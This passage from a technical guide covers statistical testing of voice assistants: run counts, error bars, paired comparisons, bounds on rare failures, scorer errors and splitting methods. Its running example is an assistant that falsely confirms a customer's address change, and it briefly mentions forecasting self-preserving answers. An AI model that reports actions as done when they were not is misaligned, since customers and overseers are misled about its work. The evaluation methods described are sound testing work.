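The last two options need the same number of new conversations, so a shop that wants to know how its assistant will handle customers' calls in general should usually add scenarios. The new scenarios have to differ in more than details, because 50 copies of the address request with different street names would probably behave more like 50 runs of one scenario.

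Repeating the same scenario more times makes sense when the question is about that scenario. For example, to learn how often the assistant falsely confirms an address change in one specific call, the shop needs to repeat that call. To plan either kind of test, the shop can run each scenario two or three times in a pilot, which is enough for a rough estimate of ρ.

Bogavelli and colleagues justified their run counts by drawing random subsets of their five runs and checking how much the score changed. On their combined accuracy measure, the middle 95% of the subset scores typically spanned 8.5 percentage points with one run per scenario and 3.4 with three. They therefore used three runs for their tests with accents and noise, and five for the main results.

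This method understates the uncertainty, because three runs drawn from a set of five overlap heavily with the full set. With all five, the spread is zero by construction, as the paper notes. If the runs are independent, the spread between subsets of k runs is smaller than the spread between fresh sets of k runs by a factor of

√(1 − k/5)

The published figures fit this formula closely. After correction, the spread is about 5.4 points for three fresh runs and 4.2 for five. Three runs are still enough to detect large differences between systems, but the three most accurate systems were less than four points apart, and even five runs are too few to rank them reliably.

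### Error bars in four benchmarks

Benchmarks differ both in how often they repeat a scenario and in what their error bars cover.

| Source | Runs per scenario | Reported uncertainty | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | 2 per condition in retail, otherwise 1 | Significance tests paired by task, in retail only | Reruns of the airline and telecom tasks |
| Meyer and colleagues | 3 | One standard error across the three runs | Choice of scenarios, changes to the service, the judge |
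| Bogavelli and colleagues | 5, or 3 with accents and noise | 95% bootstrap intervals | Other simulated callers, later changes to the service |
| Bhosale and colleagues | 5 | 95% bootstrap intervals | Other noise seeds and caller personas for the same scenario |

A bootstrap interval comes from resampling the results many times and recording how much the score changes.

The retail tests in τ-Voice show how much a score can change when a test is repeated. OpenAI's model scored 71% in the main results but averaged 67.5% over two runs of the 114 tasks. If the main results come from one of those runs, the model scored about 64% in the other. A seven-point drop in retail would lower its average over the three subject areas by more than two points. xAI's model led by only two or three points on that average in the main results, so repeating the whole test could easily change the order of the two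 models.

Meyer and colleagues state that their error bars aren't 95% intervals and reflect only variation between repeated runs of the same 100 scenarios. The bars range from 0.9 to 5.5 points, but differences of this size could easily arise even if all 11 agents were equally variable, because an estimate of variability from three runs is very imprecise. For the same reason, a 95% interval based on three runs extends 4.3 standard errors to each side, compared with about two in a large sample.

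The error bars would be wider still if they included variation from the choice of scenarios. For an agent that passes 70% of its calls, with an intraclass correlation of 0.4, the standard error would be about 2.0 points from repeated runs alone and 3.5 with the variation between scenarios added. The leading agents in that benchmark were less than two points apart, and the researchers sensibly call their order a snapshot rather than a definitive ranking.

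Bhosale and colleagues don't rank systems whose intervals overlap. They report resampling whole scenarios for one measure, success in three out of three runs, but don't specify the method for the others. If they resampled individual conversations, those intervals are probably too narrow. With five runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.4 between them, the design effect is 2.6, so the intervals should be about 1.6 times as wide. The problem would be most serious for the pedestrian scenarios, where 45 conversations per system come from only nine scenarios and would provide about as much information as 17 independent ones. The choice of scenarios matters in this benchmark, because one system's pass rate ranged from 20% to 67% across the six settings.

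Repeated runs also show only the variation that the tester allows. Bhosale and colleagues keep the same noise seed and caller persona for every run of a scenario, which makes the runs more alike than five real customers would be. If the shop makes all its runs in one afternoon, they share that afternoon's server load, so their spread will understate how much scores vary from one afternoon to another. Making the runs over several days would give an error bar that includes some of this variation.

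### The caller as a further source of variation

Each of the four benchmarks used a single caller program for its main results, so its error bars can't show how the scores would change with a different caller. Kim and colleagues give the clearest evidence that the choice of caller matters. The table gives the full results of their secret-keeping task, measured as the share of conversations in which the defender leaked the secret.

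| Attacker | PersonaPlex defends | MiniCPM-o defends | Raon defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 46% | 30% | 63% |
| MiniCPM-o | 36% | 30% | 41% |
| Raon | 31% | 28% | 39% |

Each rate comes from 120 conversations in the same 20 scenarios, so chance is unlikely to explain why Raon's leak rate ranges from 39% to 63%. Running thousands more conversations with PersonaPlex as the only attacker would give a more precise estimate near 63%, but it wouldn't reveal that another attacker gives 39%. The attacker also affects the gap between defenders, with Raon's leak rate 33 points higher than MiniCPM-o's when PersonaPlex attacks but only 11 points higher when Raon attacks.

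Kim and colleagues measured the separate effects of the model and its partner, as well as the interaction between the two, meaning behaviour that appears only in particular pairings. This interaction accounted for 32% of the variance in how often models produced backchannels. For example, PersonaPlex produced far more backchannels with Raon than with any other partner.

Averages over partners depend on which partners the test includes. The researchers added a fourth model, Lychee-FD, which leaked its secret in only 13% to 20% of conversations. Adding it lowered PersonaPlex's average success as an attacker from 46% to 38%, although PersonaPlex's earlier conversations hadn't changed. It also raised the defender's share of the variance in leaks from about half (calculated from the rates in the table) to 81%. A variance share therefore applies only to the set of models it was calculated from.

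The shop could use two or three callers and have both versions of its assistant talk to each one in the same scenarios. Three callers are too few to estimate how much results vary between callers in general, so the shop should report the results for each caller separately. If the new version does better with all three, the conclusion doesn't depend on which of them the shop chose. If it does better with only one, the shop should listen to those recordings before deciding.

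### Average success, one success and success every time

Benchmarks summarize repeated runs in three common ways. Mean success, or pass@1, is the share of all runs that pass. Pass@k is the share of scenarios that pass at least once in k runs. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs of a scenario pass, averaged over the scenarios.

These measures can rank systems differently. Suppose assistant A passes three of five runs in every scenario, while assistant B passes all five runs in half of the scenarios and none in the rest. A has the higher mean success rate (60% against 50%) and passes more scenarios at least once (100% against 50%), but B passes more scenarios in all five runs (50% against 0%).

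Something similar happened in the accuracy results of Bogavelli and colleagues, where each measure has a different leader.

| System | Mean success | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 + Sonic 3 | 50.4% | 80.9% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash + Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 43.1% | 81.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 46.7% | 71.0% | 28.3% |

The margins of error are four to six points, so the 0.3-point lead in the middle column is too small to be meaningful, and GPT-Realtime's lead in the last column is uncertain. Still, GPT-Realtime's successes seem more concentrated in the same scenarios. The measures sometimes agree. In Bhosale and colleagues' results, Grok Voice Think Fast leads on both at least one success and success every time.

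Mean success is the relevant figure for a customer who calls the shop once. Success in all k runs matters more when the same kind of call comes in repeatedly and every failure has serious consequences. Success in at least one run shows that the assistant can do the task, but it is a poor guide to service quality, because a customer who receives a false confirmation won't know to try again.

Published figures for success in all k runs are comparable only if they use the same k and the same calculation. Bogavelli and colleagues raise each scenario's measured pass rate to the fifth power and average the results. With only five runs per scenario, this tends to overestimate the probability of five passes. If the true pass rate were 50% in every scenario, that probability would be 0.5⁵, or 3%, but this calculation would give 11% on average. Using the share of scenarios in which all five runs passed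 avoids the bias. For a smaller k, the tester can calculate the share of possible sets of k runs in each scenario that contain only passes. For example, if four of five runs passed, 4 of the 10 possible sets of three contain only passes, which gives 40%, whereas 0.8³ gives 51%.

### Comparing two versions

The shop can compare its two assistants more precisely by running both in the same scenarios, because difficulty that affects both equally then cancels out. The procedure has five steps:

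1. Run both versions the same number of times in every scenario, with the same caller, noise settings and judge, and alternate between the versions.
2. Calculate each version's pass rate in each scenario, and subtract the old rate from the new one.
3. Average these differences over the scenarios.
4. Draw as many scenarios as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the runs of both versions with each scenario, and calculate the average difference again.
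5. Repeat the fourth step 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval for the difference.

Resampling whole scenarios preserves the similarity between runs of the same scenario, so the shop doesn't have to estimate a design effect. Resampling individual conversations would treat five runs of one scenario as five independent observations.

The airline figures give an estimate of how much pairing helps. In those figures, 28% of the variance came from difficulty shared across systems, 12% from difficulty specific to one system and 60% from differences between runs. Suppose each version passes about 70% of the time and has five runs in each of 100 scenarios. If the two versions used different sets of scenarios, the 95% margin for their difference would be about 9.2 points. Using the same scenarios cancels the shared difficulty and reduces the margin to 6.2 points. With pairing,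 the shop's seven-point improvement would have an interval of roughly 1 to 13 points, instead of −2 to 16. Two versions of the same assistant probably share more of their difficulty than two unrelated systems do, so pairing may help the shop even more.

Pairing also makes extra runs more useful, because variation between runs now accounts for half of the remaining variance. Ten runs per scenario would reduce the margin from 6.2 points to about 5.4.

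Ray and colleagues used a related method, a paired permutation test. The test randomly swaps or keeps the labels of the two conditions for each task, then recalculates the average difference across all tasks. After 100,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of results at least as large as the observed difference. Noise, accents and interruptions lowered xAI's score on the retail tasks by 13.2 points, from 50.0% to 36.8%. With two runs of 114 tasks in each condition, the corrected p-value was 0.044, just below the usual limit of 0.05. Detecting an improvement of three or four points will require a much larger test.

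The shop should set the number of scenarios and runs before it starts. If it keeps adding runs until the interval excludes zero, it will eventually find a difference between two identical assistants. It should also decide in advance how large an improvement would justify the change, since an interval of 1 to 13 points includes improvements too small to matter. The resampling procedure isn't suitable for very rare failures. If neither version produced a false confirmation, every resample would give a difference of zero, however few runs the shop had made.

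## How many runs a rare behaviour needs

The shop's assistant gives a false confirmation in perhaps one or two calls in a hundred. The number of runs needed depends on whether the shop wants to catch the failure once so that an engineer can study it, show that its rate is below some limit, or find out whether a new version of the assistant does it less often. Comparing the two versions takes several times as many runs as either of the other aims.

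Real rates seem to be similarly low. Meyer and colleagues found 27 mismatches between words and actions in 3,300 calls, a rate of at least 0.8%. That is an average of fewer than three cases per agent, which is too few to show which agent is the most truthful.

### Catching, bounding and comparing

Suppose the failure occurs in a share p of runs, the runs are independent, and the scorer makes no mistakes. All n runs then miss the failure with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the shop sets this probability to 0.05 and solves for n:

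n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

At a rate of 1% this gives 298.1, so the shop needs 299 runs.

The same equation gives an upper bound when no failure appears. If the true rate were 1%, 300 runs would all be clean only 4.9% of the time, so a clean set of 300 is evidence that the rate is lower. The bound is the rate at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so

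p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. The bound is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval would have an upper limit of about 3.7/n, or 1.2% after 300 clean runs.

If a shop handles 10,000 address changes monthly, its assistant could complete 300 test runs without a failure and still give nearly 100 false confirmations a month. Even a fairly good assistant, with a true failure rate of 0.5%, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. The shop can plan a larger test that allows for a few failures, since one failure in about 475 runs, or two in about 630, also puts the bound near 1%.

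For a comparison between rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of runs of each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, and 0.84 to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 1% and 2%, this is 7.84 × 0.0295/0.0001, or about 2,300 runs of each version. The table converts the runs to hours of audio at three minutes each.

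| Rate | Runs to see one failure, or to bound the rate after none | Hours | Runs per version to distinguish it from twice the rate | Hours for both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 3 | 430 | 43 |
| 1% | 299 | 15 | 2,300 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 150 | 23,500 | 2,350 |

GPT-Live calls run in real time, but the shop can hold several at once. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 voice systems on calls to an electricity company, ran up to five calls at a time. At that pace, 230 hours of audio take about two days. GPT-Live cost 19 cents per call in that test, without telephony, hosting or the backend model, which would add at most 17%. At that price, 4,600 calls would cost about $900, so many companies could afford the comparison at 1%. At 0.1%, the same comparison would cost ten times as much and take nearly three weeks.

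The rule of three shouldn't be used to compare versions. If the old assistant had no failures in 300 runs and the new one had none in 600, the new one's bound would be lower (0.5% rather than 1%) only because the shop tested it more. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such comparisons can be incoherent. Fisher's exact test is better for small counts. It calculates how often chance alone would divide the failures between the two versions at least this unevenly. If the new assistant has no failures in 300 independent runs, the difference is significant at the 5% level only if the old one has at least six in 300.

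### Exposure by turn

Some failures can occur at any turn, so a longer call gives them more chances. If the chance is 0.1% at each turn, the chance of at least one failure in ten turns is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1.0%

and in five turns it is 0.5%. If the new assistant's calls end after five turns and the old one's after ten, the new assistant will appear twice as safe even though nothing about its replies has improved.

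Some test calls end early. Ray and colleagues include two such endings in their list of errors. In one, the simulated caller hangs up because an ambiguous reply made the task sound finished, and in the other, the call reaches a ten-minute limit. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues excluded 305 of their 4,200 calls because the caller had departed from its instructions, for instance by skipping a request or hanging up while waiting. In the shop, if the caller hangs up while waiting for the address change, the test misses the moment when a false confirmation is likely.

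The per-turn calculation also assumes that every turn carries the same risk. A false confirmation can't occur before the caller has asked for a change, so counting the calls that reach that point is more useful. Suppose the shop makes 1,000 calls with each version.

| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Calls that reach the address change | 900 | 450 |
| False confirmations | 18 | 9 |
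| Rate per call | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Rate per call that reaches the change | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The new assistant is no more truthful, but half as many of its calls last long enough to test its truthfulness. The shop should publish both rates, the number of calls that reached each turn, and the reason each call ended. If the new assistant's calls end early because customers give up, the lower rate per call is not an improvement.

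Failures within a call may also share a cause. Suppose that on 1% of calls a bad line makes the assistant fail at every turn. The average failure rate per turn is 1%, so the formula would predict failures in 9.6% of ten-turn calls, but only 1% of calls have one. The formula can also predict too few failures if the assistant gets worse during a call and the tester measured the rate on opening turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) therefore bases its guarantee on the worst state a conversation can reach. If the chance of a safe reply is at least 99.9% in every state, the chance that all ten turns are safe is at least 99%. Such a guarantee weakens quickly as turns are added, and measured safety was higher than the guaranteed level on the six text models in that paper. For a long call, measuring whole conversations is simpler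 and probably more accurate than multiplying rates per turn.

### Runs that share a cause

The run counts above assume that runs are independent, which is risky for rare failures because they may be confined to a few scenarios. As an extreme case, suppose the assistant gives a false confirmation every time in 1% of scenarios and never in the others, so the overall rate is 1%. If the shop runs 300 different scenarios once each, it has a 5% chance of missing the failure. If it runs 30 scenarios ten times each, it has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of missing the failure because none of the 30 is the kind that triggers it.

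With a less extreme correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, ten runs per scenario give a design effect of 3.7, so 300 runs carry about as much information as 81 independent ones. If none of the 300 failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3.7% instead of 1%. The shop would need about 1,100 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a 1% failure at least once, and about 8,500 runs of each version to distinguish 1% from 2%. Using the same scenarios for both versions would recover some of the information lost to correlation in that comparison.

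The shop can't estimate this correlation for a failure it has never seen. If no run fails, the cautious choice is to count each scenario once, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 10% for 30 scenarios.

### When to stop

An engineer who wants an example can stop at the first failure, but shouldn't use the number of runs to estimate the rate. If the failure appears in run 10, the simple estimate is one in ten. For a true rate p, the average of these estimates over many such tests is

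p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p)

which is 4.7% when the true rate is 1%. The estimate is too high on average because the tests that happen to stop early contribute very large values.

Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this bias. The shop can also choose in advance a number of failures r, at least two, and run the test until it reaches that number. It then estimates the failure rate as (r − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of runs. If the fifth failure comes in run 401, the estimate is 4/400, or 1%. This rule gives a similar relative precision whatever the rate, but the shop can't know beforehand how long the test will take.

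*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) predicts a number of outputs such that a text model will probably produce at least that many before its first unsafe one. The method can use sequences of outputs that ended before anything unsafe appeared.

Bounds also depend on the stopping rule. Suppose the shop plans to approve its assistant after 300 clean runs, sees one failure, and adds 175 runs because one failure in 475 would also have met the limit. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing either the 300-run test or the 475-run test alone, but about a 7.5% chance if the shop can extend the first test into the second. If the shop instead repeats the whole 300-run test up to five times, the same assistant has a 22% chance of at least one clean set. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Clean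 Sheets and Checkpoints*, which discusses clean records in tests of dangerous capabilities, that a rule that changes after the results come in needs its own calculation.

### Errors by the scorer

A scorer that is accurate enough for ordinary pass rates can be useless for a rare failure. Suppose the true rate is 1%, the scorer catches 90% of false confirmations (its sensitivity), and it correctly clears 99% of the other runs (its specificity). Ten thousand runs would give these results:

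| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False confirmation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No false confirmation | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The scorer flags 1.89% of the runs, almost twice the true rate, and fewer than half of the flagged runs contain a false confirmation. If a new version cut the true rate to zero, the scorer would still flag 1% of runs.

The Rogan–Gladen correction removes this bias on average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in a form that suits failure rates:

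true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate)/(sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here the corrected rate is (0.0189 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or 1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If the scorer had a sensitivity of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, the denominator would be 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate would shift the corrected rate by ten points.

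The shop has to estimate the scorer's error rates from recordings that people have also judged, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate, which in the shop's terms is

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁]/(s + c − 1)²

where f is the flagged rate in n runs, p the corrected rate, s the sensitivity measured on m₁ real failures, and c the specificity measured on m₀ clean recordings. With 2,000 runs, 50 real failures and 200 clean recordings, the estimate of 1% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the shop couldn't even tell whether the failure exists. Most of this comes from the specificity. With 2,000 clean recordings, the margin falls to about 0.8 points. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how many recordings of each kind to label,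 and for a rare failure nearly all of the effort should go into clean ones.

With so few flagged runs, about 38 in 2,000, it is usually better for people to listen to all of them. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the scorer missed. If reviewers also listen to 300 unflagged runs and find no failures, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of unflagged runs could still be failures, which is as large as the rate the shop is trying to measure. To help find the missed failures, a program can use the order database to pick out every call in which the order kept the old address, perhaps 150 of the 2,000, and people can listen to them all in under eight hours.

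Human review is particularly important when the scorer flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a text assistant that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check failed none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the automatic judge noted 114 problems with order confirmation or the contents of the cart, but labelled 113 of them "brand voice" because its form had no suitable category. The check that blocked releases also did not use the judge's scores.

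No formula can recover a rate from such a zero. The correction gives a negative number, which researchers usually replace with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. The replacement zero means only that the scorer flagged no more runs than its false alarms would explain. Low sensitivity also weakens the rule of three. If the scorer catches only one failure in five, no flags in 300 runs puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 5% rather than 1%.

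The simulated caller can't replace a scorer. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, 54.2% of the 2,072 calls it counted as successful failed verification. Not all of these were false confirmations, since an agent could also fail by leaving out a required figure, but a caller that can't see the account will readily accept a false confirmation.

The count also depends on the scorer's categories. *SALMONN-duo* (2026), which describes a full-duplex voice agent, has a written rule for claims that a change succeeded when the tool failed, returned nothing or never finished. Another category covers invented facts, including completed actions. A false confirmation with no tool call could reasonably go into either, so a tester who counted only one might miss half of the few cases.

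### Branching from the risky moment

Most of a plain run is spent on greetings and order numbers, and most plain runs end without a failure. Branching saves the conversation just before the failure could occur and continues it many times from there. Suppose the shop makes 200 calls, and in 40 of them the assistant reaches the point where it should change the address. The shop saves those 40 and continues each one 50 times, with new random draws every time. If 100 of the 2,000 continuations contain a false confirmation, the estimated rate is

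40/200 × 100/2,000 = 20% × 5% = 1%

The shop now has 100 examples to study, whereas 200 plain calls would have given about two.

The 100 failures come from only 40 histories, so they aren't independent. A simple way to get the uncertainty right is to score each of the original 200 calls as zero if it never reached the address change, and otherwise as the share of its continuations that failed. The average of the 200 scores is the estimated rate, and their standard deviation divided by √200 is its standard error.

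Branching saves more audio when continuations of the same history are less similar. If each continuation takes 30 seconds, the whole test takes about 27 hours of audio, as much as 530 plain calls. With a correlation of 0.1 between continuations of the same history, the estimate is as precise as one from about 1,300 plain calls. With a correlation of 0.5, it is only as precise as one from about 380, so the shop would have done better with plain calls. Adding histories usually helps more than adding continuations of each history. With a correlation of 0.1, making 400 first calls and running 25 continuations from each of about 80 histories adds ten hours of audio and makes the estimate as precise as one from about 2,300 plain calls.

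The method, known as splitting, is much older than language models. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) describes earlier work on chemical reactions that uses the same design, in which several independent continuations start from one intermediate time. In that work, the intermediate time and the number of continuations are chosen by weighing the error against the computation required.

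Branching is valid only if a continuation behaves as the original call would have. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which applies splitting to communication networks, stores all the simulator state needed for a restart. For a live speech model, this state includes the model's internal memory of the conversation, buffered audio, the position within the current chunk, unfinished tool calls, the simulated caller's state and the shop's database. A tester can save all of this if the model runs locally on a simulated clock.

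Hosted models are more limited, because neither a text history nor a stored GPT-Live session can include a tool call that is still running. The shop could therefore use stored GPT-Live sessions to study what the assistant does when it first has the full address, but not whether it stops waiting when the database is slow. The failure itself is too rare to compare between restored and uninterrupted calls, but the shop can partly check the method by comparing common behaviours, such as how often the assistant reads back the address.

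The saved moments should come from real calls with the assistant. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse tests that start an agent from prepared states instead. In a published example, a text agent failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. They calculate from this, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts if each failure sends it back to the start. If it keeps its progress, the 1% limit holds for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that the agent never does better in a real attempt than it did from the prepared states, which the test can't check. A hand-written history for the shop would raise the same doubt.

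### Steering the sampling towards failures

A single branching point works well when the tester knows where the risk begins. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that branches repeatedly while a text model is writing. At each checkpoint, the program groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event, gives each group the same number of copies, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total probability.

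For example, suppose four unfinished replies each have a weight of 0.25, and one looks promising. After the checkpoint, there are two copies of the promising reply, each with a weight of 0.125, and two of the others, each with a weight of 0.375. If one of the promising copies ends in a failure, it adds 0.125 to the estimated rate. The estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups.

Poor grouping can still make the method less precise than plain sampling. On a story prompt where toxic endings had a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. It used the model's internal activations at first and a toxicity score later. Using the toxicity score throughout needed more than twice as many samples as plain sampling, and random grouping needed more than five times as many. Even with the best version, estimates from separate tests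 of 14,336 samples varied by more than the rate itself. These results don't make a strong case for using the method on hosted speech models, which expose neither their activations nor a way to copy an unfinished reply.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then weights the results to estimate the original rate. This method was more accurate than plain sampling with the same number of samples, especially for the rarest answers, but calculating the weights requires the original model's probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) needs no access to a model's internals. It searches prompts in stages, raising a severity threshold each time, and has measured how often models write far too much or repeat themselves. Severity is harder to grade for a false confirmation,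 which either happens or doesn't, than for an answer's length.

A tester who needs examples of a rare behaviour, rather than its rate, can often use simple methods. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of producing transcripts that show a chosen rare behaviour. None of the earlier training methods beat a baseline that collects real examples by plain sampling and then trains the model on them.

### Forecasting failures beyond the test

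In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. They have the model answer each prompt repeatedly to measure its elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer shows the behaviour. A few prompts usually have much higher probabilities than the rest, and a larger set of prompts will probably include some with even higher ones.

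To predict how much worse, they convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten prompts with the highest scores. They fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, then extend the line to rarer prompts. Suppose the probability is 0.1% for the worst prompt in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. On a straight line, it falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the predicted probability is 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

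Jones and colleagues tested this on text models from Anthropic, using sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. For prompts that sought instructions for dangerous substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did worse. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and its forecast was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method they were testing.

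Most of these tests read the probability of a particular output directly from the model. In a smaller experiment, closer to what a speech tester could do, the researchers sampled each of 10,000 prompts at least 100 times. In three cases out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, and their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. The forecasts all assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. They also depend on only ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can change them considerably.

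Later work has mostly looked for estimates that take less compute or are more precise. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a form of splitting to estimate the probability of individual rare events, and suggests that such estimates could improve forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses a few initial samples and similarities between prompts to decide which prompts to sample more.

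These methods were developed for text models, and there doesn't seem to be a published test of them on live speech. Time is one obstacle, since running 100 scenarios 100 times each would take 500 hours at three minutes per call. Even then, a scenario with a 0.1% chance of a false confirmation would have about a 90% chance of showing none in those 100 runs. The forecast needs ten scenarios with measurable rates, so the shop might not be able to fit the forecast's line. Branching could shorten the measurements by repeating only the last 30 seconds of each call. The shop could then test the forecast on its own data, by predicting the worst of 1,000 scenarios from 100 of them, before relying on it for a month of customers' calls.
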